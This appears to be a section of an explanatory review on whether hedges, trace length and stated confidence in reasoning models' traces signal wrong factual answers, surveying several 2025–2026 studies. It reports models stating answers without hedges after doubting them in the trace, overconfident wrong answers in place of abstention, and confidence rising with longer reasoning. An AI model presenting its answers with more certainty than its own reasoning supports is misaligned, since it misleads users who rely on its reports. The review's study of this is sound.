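Each row describes one model, and a language model did the labelling. The researchers compared finished models from different developers instead of training their own, so other differences between the models could explain part of the pattern. Even in the worst case, fewer than a fifth of the wrong answers came with flaw repetition, so repeated errors are only one source of wrong answers.

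In one mismatch, the model settles in its trace on Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band, but adds that it is "not entirely confident". The final response names Fred Hager instead, without a hedge. The paper lists Keppard as correct, though the band was Jelly Roll Morton's. A reader who saw only the final response would not know that the model had expressed doubt or that the answer had changed.

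The paper also reports that models with only one kind of training lose information about their own uncertainty. The researchers tested this by training a small classifier to predict, from a model's internal states, whether the model would answer correctly. But nine of the ten accuracies they list for this classifier are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores elsewhere in the paper. The wrong numbers seem to have ended up in the table, so the result can't support the claim.

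### Effort and abstention in 2026 models

Comparing newer models is harder because "hallucination rate" has several meanings. Zhao and colleagues divide the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a recall test covering fields such as law, health and software engineering, divides it by the number of responses that weren't correct, including abstentions. In the invented example with 100 questions, the rate would rise from 15% to 43% by the first definition and from 20% to 59% by the second.

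The plateau in accuracy still appears at the top of the effort range. In mid-September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 66% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly at its second-highest effort setting and 67% at its highest. The test's main index rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores abstentions, so a score of zero means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on this index at high effort and 43 at extra-high effort. One-point differences could be noise, and these settings are close together, so the results don't rule out larger changes between low and high effort.

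At its highest setting, Fable 5.1 scored 43 on the index. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 24% of its answers were wrong, and it gave a wrong answer to roughly seven in ten of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining or answering in part. A leading model can thus answer far more questions correctly than those of 2025 and still seldom decline to answer the rest.

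The shift from abstention to error also appears in a later model than those Zhao and colleagues studied. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) summarizes that model's system card, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model. He writes that higher effort can help but risks overthinking, "often turning 'I don't know' into a wrong answer".

More recent reports mostly compare different models, so they show the same trade-off but not that longer thinking causes it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without tools. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain, and that its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose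 by 14 points to 50%.

OpenAI, by contrast, has reported a drop in hallucinations. The rate in the company's tests fell from 12.2% to 4.2% with GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web (2026). Better recall could explain the drop, but so could more frequent abstention, which lowered the rate for Grok-3 mini.

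## Whether hedges predict wrong answers

On average, models hedge more in traces that end in wrong answers, but the link is often too weak to show whether a particular answer is right. gpt-oss-20b wrote "I'm not entirely sure" before giving the wrong year for John Mylopoulos's fellowship, but a version of the same model wrote "I think" and "wait" before giving the right country for the Manuel M. Torres Dam. Models also tend to hedge on hard questions, so a hedge may be a better sign of a hard question than of a wrong answer.

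### How to count hedges

The simplest way to detect hedges is to count words from a fixed list. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) used LIWC, a word-counting program common in psychology, whose list of tentative words includes "might" and "could". They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label teachers' remarks in mathematics lessons and explain each label. Explanations for wrong labels were five times as likely to rely on hedges. However, these were short justifications of a judgment, not reasoning traces about recalled facts.

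Word lists ignore context, which can reverse the meaning of a matched word. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (Chen, 2026) tested such lists on 85 interviews with four public figures. In one interview, the investor Ray Dalio says he can be relatively confident of some things "but never absolutely totally confident". Chen's list counted "never" and "absolutely" as signs of certainty, along with "certain" from earlier in the sentence, and scored the whole sentence as emphatic.

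Of 547 Dalio sentences that the list flagged as certain, a language model that read them whole classified 223 (40.8%) differently, including 135 as hedged. Chen describes three causes:

- The list ignores grammar, such as the negation in Dalio's sentence.
- Some words have several meanings, as in "a certain body".
- The list lacks softening words, such as the "almost" in "almost everything".

No person labeled the sentences, so the 40.8% measures how often the two methods disagreed, not how often either was wrong. But the choice of method changed the study's conclusion. By word count, Dalio sounded more certain in months when he spoke more negatively (a correlation of 0.85). With the language model's labels, the correlation was 0.21, which could be due to chance. LIWC and another published word list produced the same misleading pattern as Chen's own list.

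Searching traces for a fixed list of hedges can lead to similar mistakes. A program that ignores capitalization and has "may" on its list would count the month in "He was born in May 1896" as a hedge. A fixed list also treats all models alike, although Kou and colleagues found that some use words such as "perhaps" far more often than others.

*SELFDOUBT* deals with these differences by learning a list for each model. Its researchers asked four models, five times each, for words that people use when they are uncertain and words they use when testing an answer. They kept the words that most models gave in most runs and removed outliers. The ten hedges they started with include "maybe", "seemingly", "likely" and "reportedly". They then collected 90 traces from each model they wanted to score and extracted phrases of up to three words that appeared in at least nine of them. Each phrase *g* got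 a score:

Δ(*g*) = similarity to the checking words − similarity to the hedging words

Similarity here is measured by comparing numerical representations of meaning. Phrases with clearly positive scores went on the model's list of checks, those with clearly negative scores went on its list of hedges, and the rest were dropped. The procedure doesn't require knowing which answers are right. It helped most for models whose traces are available only as summaries. On one benchmark, the starting words alone gave an AUROC of 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.83 for the learned lists. A learned list still can't detect a negation outside its phrases.

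A language model acting as a judge can read the context, but it also makes mistakes. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used gpt-oss-20b to decide whether traces acknowledged that a hint in the prompt had influenced the answer. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the traces it flagged contained an acknowledgment, and it flagged only 31% of all the traces that contained one. Most traces contained no acknowledgment, so the judge could reach high agreement by mostly answering no. GPT-4o did better, with 87% agreement and 80% of its flags correct. Spotting hedges may be easier than this task, but a high agreement rate alone would not prove that a judge does it well.

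### A ratio of hedges to checks

*SELFDOUBT* assumes that a check can resolve a doubt. If *h* is the number of hedges in a trace and *v* the number of checking phrases, its hedge-to-verify ratio is:

ratio = *h* / (*v* + 1)

A higher ratio indicates more unresolved doubt. Adding 1 to the number of checks avoids division by zero when a trace contains none. A trace with six hedges and two checks scores 6/3 = 2, and one with six hedges and five checks scores 6/6 = 1.

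This assumption is questionable for recall. In the invented trace about Mohammed Racim, one "I think" and one "double-check" give a ratio of 0.5. Two more empty checks would lower it to 0.25 without adding any information about the date. The researchers acknowledge that checking phrases without real checking could distort the ratio, but they did not test for this.

They tested the ratio on seven models and three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many academic subjects). For comparison, they measured trace length, verbalized confidence and semantic entropy, which is how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ.

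| Signal | Responses needed per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 1 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | 0.74 |
| Verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.75 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 1 | 0.75 |
| Trace length and verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.78 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio and verbalized confidence | 1 | 0.79 |

The ratio ranked answers about as well as asking the model how sure it was, and combining the ratio with this verbalized confidence worked better than using either alone. That combination also did better than length combined with verbalized confidence, but the difference could be due to chance. On provider summaries, length combined with verbalized confidence did slightly better.

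The absence of hedges was much more informative than their presence. Of the 5,455 traces, 25.4% had no hedges, and 96.1% of those were correct. Overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that roughly 75% of the traces with at least one hedge were also correct. A hedge was therefore poor evidence of an error, because about 95% of wrong traces had one but so did about 70% of right ones. Among traces with hedges, the ratio's AUROC was only 0.70.

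How often a trace had no hedges depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Text available | Traces without hedges | Accuracy of those traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 4.3% | 90.3% |
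| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini's accuracy is based on only seven traces, four of them correct. Claude and Grok supplied 60% of the traces without hedges, so the 96.1% mostly describes those two models. For both models, the researchers saw only summaries, which may omit hedges from the original text. A hedge-free summary from Claude was still a good sign that the answer was correct on these tests, but it doesn't show that the model expressed no doubt.

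The paper also gives a higher accuracy of 99.4%, based on one person's review of the 54 hedge-free traces that the benchmarks had marked wrong. The reviewer judged that only eight contained real errors, and attributed 30 to faulty grading or answer keys and 16 to ambiguous questions. In one case, the model had chosen "period" and the answer key had "row number on periodic table", which means the same thing. Counting the ambiguous cases as errors gives 98.3%. The reviewer did not check the 1,330 traces marked correct, so the review could only raise the accuracy. Those traces could include lucky guesses and answers that matched mistakes in the key, which makes 96.1% the safer figure.

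None of the three benchmarks tests recall in the sense used here. MMLU-Pro requires a lot of stored knowledge, but it lists up to ten possible answers, so a model can recognize the right one or rule out the others. A model asked for an obscure birth date has no such list. Confident errors may be more common on questions like this, since nothing obvious would make a model hedge if it has stored the wrong date.

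### The accept-or-defer rule

*SELFDOUBT* turns these signals into a rule for deciding which answers to accept and which to defer, for instance to a person or a stronger model. The rule accepts every answer whose trace has no hedges. For the rest, it calculates:

*s* = (average ratio − this ratio) / spread of ratios + (this confidence − average confidence) / spread of confidence

The averages and spreads (standard deviations) come from the 90 sample traces for that model. The rule accepts the answer if *s* is at least 0. Suppose a model's ratio averages 1 with a spread of 1, and its stated confidence averages 90% with a spread of 5 points. A trace with a ratio of 2 and a confidence of 95% gets −1 for its above-average hedging and +1 for its above-average confidence. The total is 0, so the rule just accepts the answer.

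The rule accepted 71% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right, about 9 points above the accuracy for all answers. From these figures, about 58% of the deferred answers were also right, so the rule is better for choosing which answers to look up than which to reject. For Gemini, the researchers turned off automatic acceptance of traces without hedges because the sample had too few of them.

The cutoff compares each answer with the model's own average, not with a required level of accuracy. A rule set up with traces from a model that gets 4% of SimpleQA questions right would still accept a large share of that model's answers, and most of them would be wrong. Anyone who needs a particular level of accuracy needs to check a sample of accepted answers against known facts and raise the cutoff if too many are wrong.

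### Long traces and telling words

Trace length is easier to measure than hedging. In *Trace Length Is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025), Devic and colleagues proposed it as a signal of uncertainty. *U-Space* (2026) compared right and wrong traces on four sets of questions, including the trivia set TriviaQA, and found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one. But the lengths overlapped so much that length alone was a poor guide to whether a single answer was right. Some models also wrote much more than others, which spread out the lengths on TriviaQA for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

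Length can predict wrong answers very well on one kind of task and poorly on another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that length reached an AUROC of 0.84–0.93 across eight models on MATH500. When the researchers applied what they had learned on one benchmark to another, the AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22. Length was just as informative for models without reasoning training, with an average AUROC of 0.88 on MATH500 compared with 0.87 for reasoning models. A simple explanation is that hard mathematics problems take more steps in any model, but this doesn't apply to recall questions, which have no steps.

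A user can also make a trace longer or shorter for the same question by changing the effort setting. Zhao and colleagues found that this often leaves recall accuracy roughly unchanged. The length of a trace is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other traces from the same model at the same setting.

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) examined the length and wording of reasoning traces in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*. Length helped to predict which answers were correct on Omni-MATH, hard mathematics problems that the models got right about 70% of the time. It did not help on Humanity's Last Exam, expert-level questions on which accuracy was about 9%. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that length predicts accuracy only at intermediate difficulty, where questions are within the model's ability but not too easy. If the same holds for recalling facts,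 length would help least with the obscure ones that readers are most likely to want checked.

They also found that words expressing uncertainty were more informative than words expressing confidence, so errors were easier to predict than correct answers. *SELFDOUBT* reports that they linked hedging words to a relative drop in accuracy of up to 40%, which would take accuracy from 50% to 30%. The finding that confident words are less informative fits the earlier examples of confident restatement. It is also compatible with the high accuracy of hedge-free traces, because a trace with no hedges differs from one in which confident words follow hedges.

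### Hedges in answers to factual questions

The most direct evidence about factual questions comes from final answers rather than traces. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 142 questions, each in a full and a reduced form. A full question might be "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" Its reduced form is "Of which tribe was this chief?", so the model must request more information or guess who is meant. They switched thinking off for two of the models and used the lowest available setting for the other three.

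Two raters classified the answers by their wording. They labeled answers with expressions such as "I think" and "might" as hedged, and those with words such as "definitely" as assertive. They labeled everything in between as "qualified", including plain statements and words such as "likely", though *SELFDOUBT* would count "likely" as a hedge. On the answers that both raters scored, their first labels agreed only moderately. They reached full agreement only after rereading the definitions and scoring those answers again.

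As expected, hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%). But about three-quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge, and most of these were ordinary statements rather than emphatic ones. The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Ranking answers by their wording gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. The AUROC could hardly have been much higher, because about five in six answers had no hedge and so were almost all tied.

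The models were plainly guessing when they answered the reduced questions. They asked for clarification about a third of the time and otherwise answered, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Yet they hedged in only 27.3% of their wrong answers to the reduced questions, compared with 22.3% for the full ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to reduced questions mentioned the missing information or stated what the model had assumed.

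These results don't show whether hedges in a trace would have predicted wrong answers better. A final answer can leave out doubt that the trace expressed, as when a model gave Fred Hager as its answer without a hedge after writing that it was not entirely confident. The questions were also mixed, with some testing common misconceptions and 14 referring to answer options that the models never saw. Still, most users get an unhedged final answer, which in this study was weak evidence that the fact was right.

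### What a hedge does to the chance of error

The same figures show how far a single hedge should change a reader's mind. Bayes' rule works with odds, which compare the chance that an answer is wrong with the chance that it is right:

odds of error after a hedge = odds before × (share of wrong answers with a hedge / share of right answers with a hedge)

Here the last factor is 24.7 / 11.1, or about 2.2. The models were wrong 44% of the time overall, which makes the odds 44 to 56, or 0.79. Multiplying by 2.2 gives about 1.75, equivalent to a 64% chance of error. For an answer without a hedge, the factor is 75.3 / 88.9, or 0.85. Applying both factors to other starting points gives:

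| Chance of error before reading the answer | With a hedge | Without a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% | 17% |
| 44% | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | 95% | 88% |

If a model rarely errs on a type of question, most of its hedged answers are still right. If it nearly always errs, an unhedged answer provides almost no reassurance. In both cases, the model's known accuracy on such questions matters more than whether it hedged.

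The factor by which a hedge multiplies the odds of error varies. It was about 2.7 for full questions and 1.7 for reduced ones, calculated from the shares that Sadi and colleagues report for each form. The pattern is nearly reversed in the *SELFDOUBT* traces, where a hedge multiplied the odds of error by only about 1.4, while the absence of hedges divided them by about six. Absence was more informative there because hedges were common in the traces, whereas they were rare in the final answers.

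### Doubt or difficulty

Even a strong link between hedges and errors may not mean that hedges identify bad answers. In this invented example, a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones:

| Questions | Answers with a hedge | Accuracy with a hedge | Answers without a hedge | Accuracy without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 95% | 90 | 95% |
| Hard | 80 | 30% | 20 | 30% |
| All | 90 | 37% | 110 | 83% |

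Across all 200 questions, accuracy is 37% with hedges and 83% without. This gap arises only because the model both hedges more and fails more on hard questions. Among the easy questions alone, or the hard ones alone, accuracy is the same with or without a hedge. The AUROC for hedges is 0.5 within each group but 0.74 across all the questions, almost the same as the hedge-to-verify ratio's 0.75. So hedges can have a respectable AUROC on a mixed set of questions without helping to identify wrong answers among questions of similar difficulty.

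The overall signal can still be useful, because a reader often doesn't know which questions are hard for the model. In the example, checking the 90 hedged answers, 45% of the total, would catch 75% of the errors. The hedges would be useless to someone asking only about obscure facts, since all of those questions are hard. They also wouldn't help someone choose between two answers to the same question.

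A model's internal states may indicate very early how difficult a question is. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on these states and could often predict after only a few tokens of reasoning whether the answer would be correct. Most of the hedges in a long trace appear later, so they could reflect an early impression of the question instead of a problem that came up during the reasoning.

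After Sadi and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between questions and between models, the odds of a hedge were still 2.45 times as high in wrong answers as in right ones, not far below the unadjusted figure of about 2.6. So difficulty may not explain the whole link between hedges and wrong answers on factual questions. The adjustment is imperfect, though, because it treats both forms of a question as one item, even though removing the name made the question harder and hedges somewhat more common.

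### Comparing attempts at the same question

A cleaner way to remove difficulty is to have one model answer the same question several times and compare its attempts. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, did this as part of a study of 15,282 traces and other responses from 15 small open models, on six benchmarks of text and image questions. They used GPT-4o to label nine behaviors, including expressed uncertainty and self-correction. For each behavior *b*, they calculated what they call lift:

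lift(*b*) = accuracy when *b* is present − accuracy when *b* is absent

Thinking models expressed uncertainty three to seven times as often as comparable models without thinking. On MMLU-Pro, they did so in 52.8% of responses, compared with 10.2% for the other models, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 51.4% and 51.5%. How often a model expresses uncertainty therefore doesn't necessarily show how often it is wrong. Even before reinforcement learning, the version of OLMo-3 trained on example traces expressed uncertainty in 33.1% of responses, compared with 1.0% for the version trained on ordinary answers.

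Across all the text questions, responses that expressed uncertainty were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 65.3% for those that didn't. Responses that expressed uncertainty were also less accurate for seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond (51.5% versus 74.6%), although the researchers could label only the visible responses from those models.

To control for difficulty, they had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times, in a thinking and a non-thinking version. They then compared attempts at the same problem:

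| Behavior | Difference in accuracy, thinking version | Difference in accuracy, non-thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | +0.6 points | −9.4 points |
| Self-correction | +26.7 points | +7.8 points |
| Confidence that fits the reasoning | +30.5 points | +51.8 points |

In the thinking version, expressed doubt no longer predicted errors, as attempts with doubt were as likely to be right as attempts without it, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way. In the non-thinking version, doubt still modestly predicted errors. This may be because non-thinking models express doubt much less often, so it is less likely to be habit when they do.

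Self-correction was still strongly associated with correct answers, as one would expect if models often make mistakes in mathematics and sometimes fix them. But d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that attempts in which the model changed strategy were less accurate than other attempts at the same problem. Both results can be true, because correcting a step is different from abandoning an approach. The judge may also have been more likely to call a revision a correction when it led to the right answer.

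That concern is greater for "confidence that fits the reasoning", which Nyandwi and colleagues call confidence calibration and present as one of the best signs of a correct answer. GPT-4o was given the correct answer when it labeled the responses. By definition, a tentative wrong answer based on weak reasoning should count as calibrated, because its low confidence is appropriate. Yet GPT-4o labeled only 0.6% of wrong text responses as calibrated, compared with 84.7% of right ones. It seems to have treated almost any wrong answer as badly calibrated, which would make the link with accuracy nearly automatic.

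The researchers reply that the label was rare even among correct answers that came from flawed reasoning (3.4%). This shows that the label doesn't just reflect whether the answer was right, but the judge that assigned it also decided which reasoning was flawed. A reader who doesn't know the answer can't apply the label in the same way, so the result has little practical use.

Knowing the answer could also have biased GPT-4o's labels for expressed uncertainty, but phrases such as "I'm not sure" leave less room for interpretation. These labels agreed fairly well with those of three other models. The researchers also checked 120 text responses by hand and agreed with 95.1% of GPT-4o's decisions on six main behaviors. A bigger limitation is that the repeated attempts came from one small model solving mathematics problems. Doubt might still distinguish better attempts from worse ones on a recall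 question, where the model may produce a different name in each attempt.

An instruction can also change how much a model hedges. When Nyandwi and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, the share of its MATH500 traces that contained doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. The prompt changed several features of the traces, so the extra doubts may not have caused all of the loss. But when nearly every trace contains doubt, a reader can't use it to tell right answers from wrong ones.

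### Comparing traces of similar length

Longer traces have room for more hedges, so length could also produce a false link between hedges and wrong answers. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, controlled for length, question and model together. The study used existing traces from open reasoning models on H-ARC, in which the solver works out the rule behind changes to colored grids, and Cortes, which tests reasoning about relations.

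On H-ARC, traces that ended in wrong answers had about 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right traces of similar length, or about four extra hedges in a 10,000-character trace. On Cortes, the difference was too uncertain to show a link in either direction, partly because each model made only five to eight errors.

The H-ARC result and the vanishing link in Qwen3-4B come from different comparisons, so they may not conflict. Wang had only one trace per model for each puzzle, so the study compared different models on the same puzzle, not repeated attempts by one model. The same puzzle can be harder for some models than for others, and controlling for the puzzle doesn't remove that difference. Wang's word list also counted "wait" and "actually" as hedges, whereas Nyandwi and colleagues treat them as typical signs of self-correction.

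On the same H-ARC puzzle, people took longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, but models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. A person who is stuck may give up, while a model often keeps writing. Readers who take length as a mildly good sign, as it was for people, could therefore be misled by a model's trace.

Repetition, rather than hedging, distinguished wrong traces on Cortes from right ones. Their share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher than in right traces of similar length. The Mylopoulos trace also contained such repetition. As its wording grew more confident, a count of hedges would have fallen, but a count of repeated phrases might have risen.

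## Whether hedging and checking improve the confidence a model reports

A user can ask the model how likely its answer is to be right instead of counting hedges. On trivia questions, models that hedge, check and weigh alternatives before giving a probability usually give a better one than models that don't. But the probability is still far too high on obscure facts, and longer reasoning can raise it further.

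### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a subset of Natural Questions that excludes ambiguous questions, tested recall. The other four datasets were multiple-choice. Each model had to answer the question, assess its own thinking and choose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

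In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a lower ECE, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC. The three exceptions were all on multiple-choice questions. On recall questions, the results for three of the pairs were as follows, with the non-reasoning model first:

| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
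| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

Better recall can't explain the improvement, because accuracy was similar or lower. GLM-Z1's accuracy on NonambigQA was 7 points lower than GLM-4's, yet it stated its confidence more accurately. All the reasoning models were still overconfident on NonambigQA. They got about half the questions right but rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

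The count of 33 may be slightly inflated. The paper lists identical scores for QwQ and for Qwen3 with thinking on, to the third decimal on all six sets, which looks like a copying error. It gives separate figures for Qwen3 in a further test, where the models were given the names of the confidence levels without the percentages. Turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778. The parameters were the same in both modes, so the text the model wrote must have caused the difference.

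### Deleting hedges and alternatives

Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the text helped by editing the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and having the model give its answer and confidence again after reading the edited version. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. In one version, it removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". In another, it removed alternatives and backtracking, leaving only the text that supported the final answer.

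| Text the model received | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No assessment of its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without hedges, the model became more overconfident, but its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it now almost always stated either 95% or 65%. If it had used only those two levels, the reported scores would imply that it stated 95% for about 62% of its answers and got about 94% of those right, while it stated 65% for the rest and got about 38% of those right. The 95% level was therefore accurate, and nearly all of the overconfidence came from the answers given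 65%.

The researchers attribute the higher AUROC to using only two levels, but that can't fully explain it. If higher confidence always went with higher accuracy, merging ten levels into two would only create ties, which can't raise AUROC. Either the original levels were partly out of order, or the edited text separated right answers from wrong ones more cleanly. GPT-4.1, which edited the traces, could have contributed to this separation because it probably knew many of the answers and may have left more doubt in the traces that were wrong.

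The edits could also change what a trace claimed. In a trace about which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant, the model had written that it didn't recall any orders of that name from Sweden or Norway. GPT-4.1 changed this to say that there were none, but left in "Wait, maybe it's from another country." The researchers checked 100 of the traces edited to remove hedges and judged 91 acceptable.

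Removing the alternatives and backtracking did more damage. On TriviaQA, ECE rose to about its level with no trace, and AUROC fell. These results suggest that hedging words mostly lower the stated confidence, while weighing alternatives helps the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The first effect appears on both sets of questions, but the evidence for the second comes mainly from TriviaQA. On NonambigQA, AUROC fell only from 0.749 to 0.728, and it didn't fall at all relative to the second row of the table. That row may be the fairer comparison because GPT-4.1 received only the text before the model's assessment of its own confidence.

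### Showing a model how to think slowly

Non-reasoning models also improved when Yoon and colleagues gave them three example traces from the R1-derived model. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy hardly changed. On NonambigQA, its ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126, which was better than GLM-Z1's. The other two models improved on every measure, but by smaller amounts.

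Three examples can't teach a model many facts, so GLM-4 must already have had some information about which answers it was likely to get right. If the examples had only prompted it to lower every estimate, AUROC would not have changed.

When the researchers appended "Wait" to finished traces and let the models continue, calibration did not consistently improve. They suggest that the quality of the thinking matters more than the quantity.

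### When more reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and an early Gemini reasoning model on five sets of questions, asking the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models often reported confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. Calibration was among the worst on SimpleQA, the only set without answer options, where every model got fewer than 40% of the questions right.

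The researchers also varied how much o3-mini and Claude reasoned. On GPQA's science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. This fits the earlier finding that longer reasoning adds few correct answers on recall questions but makes models more willing to answer.

Mei and colleagues then looked only at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence, and the rise means that both models became more confident in wrong answers. However, Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC. If confidence in right answers rose just as much, stated confidence would still separate right answers from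 wrong ones as well as before.

In a more deliberate check, a fresh session of the model received the question, the earlier trace and the answer, and had to state its confidence in the answer without changing the answer. In one example, the model had guessed with 75% confidence that Jasper Johns commissioned a splash piece from the sculptor Richard Serra in 1961 (the correct year is 1969). When asked to find flaws in the trace, it noted that the date was based on inexact biographical guesses and lowered its confidence to 20%.

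Asking models in neutral terms to think about their traces slightly raised average expected calibration error (ECE) and also raised it on SimpleQA. Asking them to find flaws lowered ECE on SimpleQA, with large improvements for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude became more overconfident when it reviewed its traces, and the share of its answers stated with 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

A lower ECE doesn't show that the check found the wrong answers, because an overconfident model can also lower its ECE by reducing every confidence estimate, including those for right answers. The results on StrategyQA, an easier set, give some reason to suspect that this happened, because the most critical version of the request made calibration slightly worse there.

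### A weak case for calibration drift

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning beyond a certain length makes models overconfident. In their theory, the first few words commit a model to a hypothesis, and the rest of its reasoning tends to support that hypothesis. The trace about John Mylopoulos's fellowship, in which 2005 went from a guess to a near certainty, would illustrate this well.

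Their experiment provides little support for the theory. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, 47 trick questions on subjects such as counting and logic, and prompted it to reason at four lengths. They report ECEs of 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015, in order from no reasoning to the most. Even if these figures are right, calibration was best with the longest reasoning. Only 42% of all the responses in the study were usable, and the researchers note that uncertain responses may have been more likely to be unusable.

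The figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports that average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 percentage points without reasoning and by 25 points with the most reasoning. ECE can't be smaller than this difference, because it averages the size of the gap in each bin, so positive and negative gaps don't cancel out. The true ECEs must therefore have been at least 0.49 and 0.25. Measured by the difference between average confidence and accuracy, the model was least overconfident when it reasoned the most.

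### Harder questions and different scales

The results of Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues are easier to reconcile, because the first study compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones and the second compared reasoning models at different levels of effort. Some reasoning may improve a model's confidence estimate, while further reasoning makes the model more confident without giving it new facts.

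The questions differed too. Most of the models in the first study got 70–80% of the TriviaQA questions right, so even a model that always stated 90% would have been only moderately overconfident. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, show how much the choice of questions matters by testing one reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, on four sets of factual questions:

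| Questions | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Approximate average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 91% |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 88% |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 80% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 73% |

The last column estimates stated confidence by adding ECE to accuracy. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that the model was overconfident at every level and because some responses stated no confidence. Accuracy fell by 66 points from the easiest set to the hardest, but stated confidence fell by only about 18, far less than it should have.

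The way researchers ask for the confidence may matter just as much. When Yoon and colleagues let models state any probability instead of choosing one of ten named levels, much of the reasoning models' advantage in calibration disappeared. These are the results on NonambigQA, again with the non-reasoning model first:

| Models | ECE, ten named levels | ECE, any probability | AUROC, any probability |
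|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
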